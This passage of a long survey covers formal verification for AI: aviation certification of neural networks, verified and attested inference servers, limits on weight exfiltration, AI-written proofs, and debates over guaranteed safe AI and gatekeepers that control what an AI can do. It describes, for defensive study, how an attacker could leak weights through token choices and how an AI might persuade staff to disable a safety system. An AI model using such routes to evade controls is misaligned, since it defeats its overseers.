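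Conventional aviation standards expect engineers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this doesn't work for neural networks because nobody can trace a requirement to individual weights. Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, also loses its meaning, because a single test can exercise every neuron.

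The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with the concept of learning assurance. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks applicants to control the quality of their data, give quantified bounds on how well the model generalises, and show that moving the model from the training environment to the aircraft doesn't degrade its behaviour. If the hardware or software platform changes, applicants have to reassess which evidence still applies. The last two requirements largely overlap with the deployment contract, though EASA asks for a demonstration, not necessarily a formal proof.

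The guidance is not yet binding law. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present.

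In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification, the formal approval of a development tool, if something independent fully verifies its output. This principle could matter for AI-written proofs, because an agent whose proofs pass a small proof checker seems to meet this condition, although people would still have to review the specification.

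Formal methods are a recognised but optional part of aviation certification. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* studied how formal methods could support learning assurance, particularly for neural networks. According to Cofer's (2023) slides on the project, one goal was to propose formal methods as an anticipated means of meeting key certification objectives. The project's practical example estimated the remaining useful life of equipment. A later EASA research project on approving machine learning used ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases.

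Regulators have so far accepted neural networks only for functions much less critical than collision avoidance. Aviation components are graded from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude machine-learning components at levels A and B. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved a means of compliance for a small Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes. This function is level D, and the pilot can ignore its recommendations.

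The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which both regulators could recognise. Its first version covers only levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft due by 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is mainly concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The concern seems justified, because a perfectly documented process could still have produced the ACAS Xu networks.

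ONNX operations still lack a formal definition. A working group called SONNX is developing an ONNX profile for safety-related systems. *SONNX*, which Jenn presented at a 2026 conference, describes the group's aims and initial results. Critical Software, a company in the group, describes a workflow for specifying individual operations and checking their properties by machine.

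## Expert surveys and case reports on the software beneath large models

Engineers can specify distances and speeds because they can measure them. A large language model answers questions on any subject, and nobody knows how to write a condition Q that is true of its good answers and false of its bad ones. Without Q there is no network contract to prove. Some researchers therefore leave the model's behaviour unspecified and try to prove that the software and hardware beneath it protect the model, isolate its users from one another and run it faithfully.

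A theorem of this kind has the form

for every network f: Secure(server(f)),

where server(f) is the serving software with the network f loaded into it. The proof never looks inside f, so the number of parameters doesn't matter, and developers can retrain the model without redoing the proof. For the same reason, the theorem is equally true of a network that gives harmful answers.

### Properties worth proving

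Isolation between users is easy to write down. If users A and B send the inputs a and b, and out_A is everything that A can observe, isolation requires

out_A(a, b) = out_A(a, b′) for all a, b and b′.

A server satisfies noninterference if what user A observes does not depend on what user B sends. Ordinary inference servers violate this in small ways. Rounding can depend on the batch size, so the last digits of the probabilities that A receives can reveal how busy the server is. Prefix caching causes a more serious leak. The server keeps its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. If all users share one cache, A can test a guess at the beginning of B's prompt by sending it and checking whether the answer arrives sooner than usual.

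The same formula can't protect the weights, because every useful answer depends on them. A limit on outgoing data is more realistic. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes verified network infrastructure that stops a machine or an AI agent from uploading more than a set amount. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up one terabyte. If its server may send out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who controlled all the outgoing traffic would need about 100 days to copy the weights, or somewhat less if they compress well. The limit doesn't stop someone from training an imitation on the model's ordinary answers.

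*AI Security Priorities* also includes proposals for machines shared by several AI agents. One is a programming environment with interfaces that no agent can bypass, so that engineers could understand one component without reading the code of the others. This would require verified compilers or language runtimes. Another is an audit log with a proof that no entry is missing or altered.

Faithful execution is the most ambitious of these properties. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes Keystone, a new project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, funded by ARIA, a British research agency. Its researchers plan to build verified software for serving language models, partly because the specification is unusually clean. A transformer computes the next token as a well-defined function F of the weights w and the preceding tokens. Real servers add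 optimisations such as continuous batching, which lets new requests join a batch as others finish, and paged attention, which spreads each request's intermediate results over small blocks of memory. A typical bug would be to give a block to a new request while an older request is still using it. The proof has to show that the optimised server still computes F for every request, whatever else it is doing.

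Such a proof would also establish most of the isolation property. If out_A(a, b) = F(w, a) for every b, then out_A(a, b) = out_A(a, b′) for any b and b′. The proof would cover the content of the answers but not their timing, so A could still exploit the shared cache.

### Asking the experts

Whether any of this is feasible at the scale of a commercial AI service is partly a matter of judgement. Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving consulted experts on this question for a RAND report published in June 2026. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page about the report, they set out to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

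Few people know both proof assistants and GPU clusters well, so any panel on this subject is likely to be small. Small panels are good at finding obstacles but much worse at measuring how widely experts hold a view. If a fifth of all experts know about an obstacle, the chance that none of 20 randomly chosen experts mentions it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But if 14 of those 20 call a layer of the stack tractable, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts who agree runs from 46% to 88%.

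Real panels aren't random samples either. People who have spent their careers on formal methods may be too hopeful about them, or may know better than anyone why projects fail. Their estimates of the labour involved also go out of date quickly. In Donaldson's experience, the best AI models of late 2025 brought a step change in formal proof, so experts who rely on earlier projects may greatly overestimate the work required. Completed projects are a useful check on expert opinion, but there are few of them.

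### The price of a verified kernel

The standard comparison is the seL4 kernel, whose 2009 proof was the first of its kind. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the effort at 11 person-years, not counting reusable frameworks. The team wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or more than 23 lines of proof per line of code. The verified C compiler CompCert needed fewer lines of proof, by Donaldson's figures about 32,000 for 6,000 lines of compiler, plus 4,000 lines that define the languages involved.

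Heiser considers seL4's cost no higher than that of conventional high-assurance engineering, which gives no guarantees, but thinks that only such a widely reusable component can justify it. The cost also rises steeply with size, since verification effort grows roughly with the square of the length n of the specification. Splitting a system into k equal modules would in theory reduce the effort from n² to

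k·(n/k)² = n²/k.

Verifying ten modules separately would then take a tenth of the effort. In practice, the modules' specifications are longer in total than the original specification, and seL4's functions depend on each other too much to be split up this way.

Maintenance adds to the work of verification. Adding one feature to the kernel's communication system took about a person-year of re-verification. Heiser (2020) explains in *The seL4 Microkernel* that the project accepts a change to the main code only if the proofs still hold or someone has updated them. The proofs have grown to well over a million lines.

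seL4 stays small by leaving almost everything out. It provides isolated compartments and controlled communication between them, while file systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs on top. Linux has about 20 million lines of code, most of it with full access to the machine. In a study that Heiser cites, moving to a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of critical Linux vulnerabilities and made another 55% less than critical. These gains come from the design alone, before anyone proves anything.

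Several of the remaining assumptions matter for AI servers in particular:

- The proofs apply to a single processor core, whereas AI servers have many. Verification of a version for several cores is in progress.
- The version with strict limits on each program's processor time is still unverified. Heiser expects its proof in 2027.
- The proofs don't rule out leaks through timing, the channel that a shared prefix cache opens.

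Meier, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *seL4 as a CPU Driver* that seL4's assumptions about hardware don't match reality either. A modern chip contains many small processors with their own firmware, some of which may be able to reach memory that the kernel is assumed to control. They propose to describe the actual hardware formally and use that description to derive which parts the software has to trust.

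Device drivers are another obstacle. Some can be rewritten. A second-year student wrote an Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Heiser reports early signs that automatic tools can verify components of the LionsOS driver's size one at a time, because seL4 enforces the boundaries between them. GPU drivers are far larger. LionsOS can run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, where it can't damage the rest of the system. But confining a GPU driver this way does little to protect the weights and the users' prompts from it, because the driver handles the memory that holds them.

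### From one machine to a data centre

The muInference project avoids this problem by not using a GPU. It boots a minimal CPU inference program directly on seL4, and the system's small size leaves little for an attacker to target. The kernel's proof helps to isolate the inference program from other components, but it doesn't cover the program's own arithmetic, so it wouldn't rule out an error such as reading a table of weights in the wrong order. muInference shows that a model can run on a verified kernel, although a commercial service needs far more computing power than CPUs provide.

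RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for whole facilities that aims for Security Level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines this level as protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers. RAND's design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. It reserves formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance, including the protocols for passing data between parts.

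This makes the proofs smaller, because a data diode physically enforces a one-way flow that would otherwise have to be proved for the network software, and each component has only the functions it needs. Diodes can't seal an inference service completely, since it has to send answers out, but they can force the outgoing data through a few narrow points. A simple verified program at those points could enforce a limit such as the 10 gigabytes a day mentioned above.

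RAND holds that operators could build such centres now with proven technologies, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. The report is therefore evidence only about a design, and nobody yet knows from experience what a centre costs. Because the restrictions are severe, with limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside, RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software suits formal proof very well because nobody has to redo the proof, but commercial AI companies update their serving software all the time.

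Ordinary cloud services can use confidential computing instead. The processor encrypts a protected program's memory and signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it has loaded. A white paper from Anthropic gives design principles for an inference service of this type, which can protect the users' data, the model's weights or both. The design covers the procedure for loading the model and the environment where developers build the protected software, because a backdoor added during the build would receive a valid attestation. A theorem about a program is of little use to remote customers unless they can tell that the server is running it. Attestation lets them check this, but it doesn't show that the program is correct.

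### Evidence that a given model ran

A customer may also want to know whether the provider ran the model it advertised. The provider could substitute a cheaper model, quantise it more heavily or return stored answers, and the customer would see nothing unusual in any single reply. Comparing fingerprints of the results doesn't settle the question, because honest runs can differ in their last bits. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that repeated training runs differ even more, so a mismatch after retraining proves nothing. Customers then have to rely on signed records of the training, and an attacker who controls the signing system can produce valid records for a poisoned model.

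For inference, cryptography offers a stronger kind of evidence. The provider first publishes a commitment c, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer y to an input x, it sends a zero-knowledge proof of the statement

there are weights w such that commit(w) = c and y = F(w, x).

The customer can check the proof without learning w, and without repeating the whole computation. A classical test for matrix products shows how checking can be so much cheaper than computing. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C for three n × n matrices. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

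A × (B × r) = C × r.

This check takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product in the usual way takes n³. For n = 4,096, that is 50 million instead of 69 billion. If C is wrong, some row of A × B − C contains a non-zero number, and the test passes only if that row's product with r is zero. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, the chance of this is at most 1/p, which is negligible for a large prime. Many proof systems build on random checks like this and add cryptography to hide the weights.

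The provider has much more work to do. A ReLU, for example, is not a sum or a product, so the provider has to show whether its input is negative, perhaps by writing the number out in bits and adding a condition b·(b − 1) = 0 for each bit b. Such proofs also usually need whole numbers instead of floating point, so F is a fixed-point version of the model, which may differ from the one that runs on GPUs elsewhere. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) traces the overhead from the AI workload through the proof system and its basic operations down to the hardware, and lists seven open problems that stand in the way of practical use. One is finding number formats that suit both AI and proofs.

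Statistical checks take far less computation. DiFR, a method designed for servers whose results vary slightly, compares the provider's tokens with those from a trusted copy of the model. A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. If the provider and the checker use the same random numbers, they should nearly always pick the same token, except where rounding changes a close choice. Suppose an honest provider disagrees with the trusted copy on 1% of tokens, and one that secretly uses a coarser version of the model disagrees on 5%. In 600 tokens, the checker expects 6 disagreements from the honest provider and 30 from the dishonest one. If disagreements are independent and the checker raises an alarm at 16 or more, it will wrongly accuse about one honest provider in 2,000 and miss fewer than one dishonest provider in 500.

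The same comparison can help protect the weights. An attacker inside the server could smuggle them out by choosing between plausible tokens, so that one choice stands for 0 and another for 1. At one bit per token, a terabyte takes eight trillion tokens. If the random numbers are fixed and a checker compares the tokens, the attacker can hide data only in the few places where rounding could explain a different token.

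None of these methods shows that F is the right function. A provider could produce a valid zero-knowledge proof that the small example network returned −0.5 for the badly scaled input (1, −1), even though that output violates y > 0. The table compares what each kind of evidence establishes.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the customer still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the serving program | Every run computes F | That the server runs this program; the hardware |
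| Attestation | A named program was loaded | The chip's maker; the program itself |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One answer came from the committed weights | The definition of F; the cryptography |
| Statistical re-run | The checked answers fit the trusted copy | The trusted copy; the choice of threshold |

### AI-written proofs and their cost

Only the proof about the program covers all runs in advance, and the main objection to it has been the effort it takes. AI systems have changed this because they can write proofs, which are hard to find but easy to check. A proof assistant rejects a wrong proof no matter who wrote it, so an unreliable author may waste time but doesn't endanger the result.

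In one early case, an AI-assisted verification of the borrow checker for Move, a programming language for digital assets, produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, or about 1,400 lines a day. The borrow checker is the part of the compiler that rejects programs in which a reference could point to data that has since moved or changed. The seL4 team wrote about 80 lines per person per day, assuming 220 working days in a person-year. Line counts are a crude measure, since AI-written proofs can be longer than necessary and the seL4 team had to work out methods that later projects could reuse. But the AI-assisted rate is about 17 times higher, and longer proofs seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

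Donaldson had never used Lean before proving, with AI assistance, a sizeable theorem about which sets of data a random generator can produce. Larger projects followed in 2026, including the agent-written Kuiper kernels and security software. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person used AI agents on ordinary consumer subscriptions to build and verify a whole stack in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture.

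| Project | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, first proof | 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C | 11 person-years |
| Move borrow checker | 39,000 lines | 27 working days |
| *AI with Authority* | Application, intermediate layers and chip design | One person, five weeks |

The last row is remarkable because expert teams took years to build earlier verified stacks, but it is a single case. The designer was a specialist in formal methods, the strength of the verification varies between layers, and the paper does not claim that other researchers could do the same. The stack was also new, so the designer could choose components that are easy to verify, which is not possible for someone verifying an existing GPU driver.

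Language models may change how proofs are maintained even more than how they are written. Donaldson points to growing evidence that the models are good at repairing proofs after the code changes, a task that took the seL4 team a person-year for a single feature. Agents could also help with verifiers that rely on SMT solvers. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have seen verified code stop verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits, which delayed deployments on one project. An agent could keep adjusting hints and settings until the proof works again.

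Donaldson is less confident that AI will help with fully automatic methods such as model checking, because a language model can't reduce the number of states a system has. The same presumably applies to network verifiers that split a problem into exponentially many cases. AI can help researchers improve such tools, but NP-completeness still limits the tools.

Measurements of AI's skill at proofs can also mislead, because many tests for Lean draw on mathlib, its large library of mathematics, and software proofs look different. VeriSoftBench takes its 500 tasks from 23 software-related projects, including compilers and type systems. Clark Barrett, Swarat Chaudhuri and others lead CSLib, a project to build a shared Lean library for computer science like mathlib. Common definitions would save each project from writing its own and make their theorems easier to combine. The benefit for AI infrastructure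 depends on what the library covers, since textbook algorithms are only a small part of a serving system and much of the rest is device handling, scheduling and network code.

Cheaper proofs don't by themselves shrink the trusted base, as the bug in Lean's runtime beneath the verified compression library lean-zip showed. The usual theorem for such a library also leaves a gap of its own:

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every x.

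The theorem covers only archives that the library itself has made. It would still be true if a damaged or malicious archive from elsewhere made the program use up all the computer's memory. An agent could prove a second theorem about arbitrary archives, but only if someone asked for it.

### Whether specifications get cheaper too

Suppose that specification and review make up 20% of the work on a verified system and proof makes up 80%. If proofs become 17 times cheaper, the total falls to

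0.2 + 0.8/17 ≈ 0.25

of its former size. The project is then four times cheaper, and even free proofs would make it only five times cheaper. The true shares vary between projects and few teams have published them, but savings on proofs soon leave the specification as the largest cost.

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois, distinguishes tasks that are difficult from tasks that only require a lot of resources. Proofs have turned out to be mostly a matter of resources, but specifications are partly difficult because the people who commission a system often haven't decided what it should do in unusual cases, and no amount of computing power can substitute for that decision.

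AI can still help with specification by drafting one from documentation, turning it into a program and running it on examples, so that people can react to concrete behaviour instead of formulas. Donaldson recommends testing specifications with randomly generated inputs. Another check is to prove properties of the specification itself. The seL4 team proved that theirs enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a mistake in the specification that broke one of these would have made the proof fail. Heiser adds that no list of such properties can be complete, because what people expect of a system is informal. An agent that writes both the specification and the properties may repeat the same misunderstanding in each.

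AI infrastructure is easier to specify than most software because F and noninterference can each be written in one line, but both leave choices open. F is a function on real numbers, so the specification has to state whether the server must return exact bits or may deviate, and by how much. Many of the Kuiper kernels have proofs that set no limit on this deviation. Strict noninterference would forbid response times that depend on how busy the server is. An operator could meet that requirement by reserving hardware for each user, which is expensive, or could allow some leakage and state a limit in bits per hour.

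## Arguments about what a proof of software cannot cover

A server proven to run its model faithfully returns whatever the model computes, including dangerous advice. The proof shows that the program meets its specification, but someone still has to judge whether the specification fits the real world. Researchers disagree about how much of that judgement mathematics can replace.

### Properties that are easy and hard to state

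Local robustness around an image x takes one line:

for all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i: f(x′) = f(x).

This specification is easy to write because it involves only numbers. It doesn't require f(x) to be correct, so a network that labels a pedestrian as a lamp post can satisfy it. It also covers few of the changes that occur in practice. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, points out that real disturbances come from rain, fog and alterations to the scene. Even shifting the image sideways by one pixel usually exceeds the limit on how much each pixel may change. Where a dark coat with brightness 0.1 meets a pale wall with brightness 0.9, the shift changes pixels by 0.8, about 100 times a typical limit of 2/255.

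A useful specification cannot require robustness around every image. Any image can be turned into any other in 128 steps that each change every pixel by at most 2/255, so if no step may change the label, all images must have the same label. Someone therefore has to choose the images around which robustness should hold, which requires knowing what they show.

The property people actually want is

for all x: if x shows a pedestrian, then f(x) = "pedestrian".

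There is no formula for "x shows a pedestrian". Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle, for example by requiring it to stop before hitting any large object. This works only with a perception contract for the distances to objects, and it doesn't help with rules that depend on what the object is, such as giving way to a person waiting at a crossing.

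Harmless advice is even harder to specify. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be safe for one reader and dangerous for another who has liver disease. The text is the same in both cases, so the specification has to refer to what happens to the reader. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers forbidding only advice that the system believes to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden phrases, may work well until a capable system optimises against it and finds harmful advice that avoids every phrase.

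### The case for proof as a means of control

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is humanity's best tool for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI). However intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little compute, so people can use an AI's proof without trusting the AI.

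Their plan starts with proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Special hardware would run only such code. "Provable contracts" would extend the same check to physical actions, so that a drone could take off or a DNA synthesiser could start only after secure hardware had confirmed that a formal condition holds. In their example, a terrorist group using AGI to design and release a virus would have to get past separate checks in the design software, the graphics processors, the synthesiser and the drones.

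Tegmark and Omohundro propose that neural networks discover useful algorithms, which AI would then rewrite as ordinary code with proofs. They don't propose to verify today's language models, and they expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy for proof. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. They acknowledge that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, and suggest starting with simpler ones, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

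They also hold that a malicious AGI will very likely find a vulnerability in any system that has no safety proof. That is plausible for large programs. But a proof rules out only the attacks that its model can represent, so a system with a proof may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a more general framework called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification in that model.

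Suppose an AI proposes how much water to release from a reservoir before a storm. The water is 8 metres deep, and the dam overflows at 10. The world model gives tomorrow's level as

8 + inflow − release,

and adds only that the inflow exceeds 3 metres with a probability of at most one in a million. The specification limits the chance of an overflow to one in a million per day. The verifier then has to check whether 8 + 3 − release ≤ 10. It accepts a release of 1.2 metres and rejects 0.5. A gatekeeper passes on only the plans that the verifier accepts, so nobody needs to understand how the AI came up with them.

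The example also has a specification error. The specification covers only the dam, so a plan to release all 8 metres at once would pass, even though it might flood the valley below.

The world model doesn't need to predict the rain exactly. It covers every distribution of rainfall that respects the stated limit, which is useful when there is no good reason to prefer one distribution. In general, the guarantee has the form

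for every model m in M: P_m(harm) ≤ δ,

where M is the set of models that the engineers consider possible and δ is the permitted probability of harm.

The guarantee is therefore probabilistic even if M contains the truth, and M may not contain it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for the second kind of uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

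(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For the reservoir, the proof limits the risk of an overflow to less than 0.04% over a year. But if the model has a 0.1% chance (ε) of being wrong each day, the probability that it stays right all year may be as low as 0.999³⁶⁵, or 69%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the model, and the verifier can't supply ε.

The framework allows very different degrees of rigour. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete account of everything humans might want. A reader therefore learns little from the label "guaranteed safe" without knowing which levels a system reaches.

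### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has precise symbolic models of most things an AI could harm. A proof that a drone or self-driving car would never hurt anyone would be worth a lot of money, but no such product comes with one.

The standard example comes from biology. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, possibly over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal bacterial cell, while a human body has around 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start a simulation of the body are also missing. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the brain, took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library,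 says that proving a DNA sequence harmless would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, but a model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that if AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weak, because a safety model has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works and can correct it along the way.

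Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, gives a better answer in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, a model can correctly set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value, and that limit may be enough for a proof. The reservoir model works the same way.

A cautious model can be true but useless. If engineers knew only that the inflow would stay below 20 metres, even emptying the reservoir would not guarantee safety, and the verifier would reject every plan. A model of a person reading an email would have to allow for a huge range of reactions, some harmful, so the verifier might reject every email. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates point to well-understood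 closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but to general AI to argue that it is needed. That criticism seems fair for the broadest claims, but less so for the reservoir example.

Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in adding that monitoring a running system would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. The guarantee depends on the model, so if a gauge records an inflow of 4 metres, the operators learn that their proof may no longer apply.

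For DNA, Omohundro's reply in the same discussion is to ask for less. A biosafety board would approve a list L of permitted sequences, and the machine would need only the property

for every sequence s: if the machine makes s, then s is in L.

Ordinary program verification could establish this for the control software without a theory of biology. The board still makes the biological judgement. This proposal is much more credible than the demand in the 2023 paper for designs that are provably safe for humans, but it is also less ambitious.

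### Is this the machine in the proof?

A valid proof about a synthesiser's design doesn't show that the machine in a laboratory follows that design, because the machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Critics point out that a thorough inspection could require taking the machine apart and comparing it with confidential plans. Inspectors would also have to repeat this, because the machine can change afterwards. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware it runs on.

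Attestation helps with the software, but customers still have to trust the chip's maker. Dalrymple and colleagues describe hardware that would erase its private keys when it detects tampering, so that an altered machine could no longer identify itself as the verified one. This protection depends on the tamper sensors, and showing that they work requires a separate physical argument.

Omohundro argues that proofs about the software are enough if an adversary can attack only through the digital channels the designers intended. To cover physical attacks, a proof needs a model of the device and of what the attacker can do to it.

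This condition can fail even when the attacker never touches the machine. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. Every instruction is legal, but the memory no longer behaves as assumed in the proof. A claim about digital boundaries therefore includes a claim about electronics, though a much smaller one than a claim about human bodies.

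### Proofs about the network or about what surrounds it

Hatfield-Dodds also considers model weights intractable to reason about, since even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. This is convincing for language models, though parameter count alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Hatfield-Dodds also dismisses proofs that treat floating-point numbers as reals as irrelevant to the program that runs. That is too sweeping, because such a proof still holds for the program when its margin exceeds a proved bound on the rounding error.

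Some researchers who apply formal methods to AI security go further and regard proofs about learned components as a dead end. They consider the work on compact proofs close to a negative result, because such proofs would take too much computation for full-size transformers. Solvers already prove useful properties of small controllers, which contradicts the general claim, but nobody has yet shown how to overcome this problem for large models.

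The same researchers think proofs about infrastructure are well worth having. They want verified login software, verified web encryption, and a verified interface that lets an AI affect the outside world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification from the AI's overseers. They treat this interface as one layer of defence among several, because the proof rules out mismatches between the code and the specification, but the specification could still be bad and the code could still leak information through timing. AI-written proofs make such work much cheaper. A hardened power grid would also be valuable even if the worst fears about AI are wrong.

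Hatfield-Dodds also supports verified software, but not as a substitute for making the AI itself safe. Explicit code probably won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using neural networks. A system that only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as someone writes a loop that carries out its answers.

Omohundro proposes putting gatekeepers between an AI and its actions, whatever kind of system the AI is. This works for actions with a written specification, but a gatekeeper that checks only for malicious code would let through an email that persuades an employee to disable a safety system.

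### How ARIA restated its aims

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, began with an ambitious plan. Dalrymple (2024) subtitled its first thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, "constructing guaranteed safety". The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

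In November 2025, ARIA dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had repeatedly exceeded expectations and would soon have many of the required skills anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet.

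Under the second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme moves £18 million from the cancelled phase to open-source tools for modelling and proof, with applications starting in cybersecurity. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. As a precedent, Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

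ARIA changed its plan because of the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, not because an experiment failed, so the change is not evidence that the original plan was technically impossible. But the programme's first results will now mostly concern software, where critics already expect proofs to work, and will reveal little about gatekeepers for general-purpose AI. Energy systems, medical devices and scientific models remain later goals. The thesis suggests that for scientific models, verification may have to check consistency instead of correctness.

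The new thesis also discusses several of the critics' concerns. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, and the programme funds tools that help people review them, for example by finding edge cases. It lists the inspection problem as open, because anyone who relies on someone else's proof needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question.

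### Certificates for a chosen set of prompts

Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign bounds how often a language model violates a property when prompts are drawn from a stated probability distribution. These bounds do not guarantee that the property holds for every possible prompt.

*Lumos* (2025) presents a language in which users write such distributions as programs. One example starts from a graph of questions that might draw out dangerous information, with links between questions of similar meaning. The program draws n independent samples and counts the failures, k. A standard method from 1934, the Clopper–Pearson interval, then gives an upper bound on the true failure rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which uses the same method to certify filters that catch attacks, writes the bound as

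q_max = Beta⁻¹(1 − β; k + 1, n − k),

where Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of a standard probability distribution and β is the permitted chance of error. In plain terms, q_max is the highest failure rate at which seeing k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least β.

Three failures in 300 prompts give an observed rate of 1%, and with β = 0.05 the upper bound q_max is 2.6%. With no failures, q_max is 1.0%. The procedure gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. A tester would need about three million prompts with no failures to certify a rate below one in a million at the same confidence.

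*BEAVER* (2025), from the same group, replaces part of the sampling with calculation. For a single prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Suppose the responses known to satisfy the property have a total probability of 0.70, and those known to violate it 0.20. The probability of a satisfactory response then lies between 0.70 and 0.80, with no statistical error, whatever the remaining responses contain.

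To make a claim about many prompts, BEAVER still has to sample them. In its experiments with 300 prompts, it classified each prompt as risky, safe or open, and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share it classified as risky. If it classified 30 of the 300 as risky and left 60 open, the true share of risky prompts in the sample could be from 10% to 30%, but the upper end of the interval doesn't account for the open prompts because the interval is computed only from those classified as risky.

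These methods need a property that a program can check, so the specification problem applies to them too. BEAVER also tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of the code drafted in that reasoning passed the security check only because it was incomplete.

The certificate also depends on the chosen distribution. Suppose 0.5% of prompts in the distribution use an unusual phrasing, and a model fails on 60% of those prompts and never on the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.3%. A sample of 300 prompts will probably contain no failure or one, which gives a bound of 1.0% or 1.6%. An attacker who always uses the unusual phrasing succeeds 60% of the time, even though the certificate is correct.

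A limited change of distribution is manageable. If no prompt is more than c times as likely in use as in the certified distribution, the failure rate in use is at most

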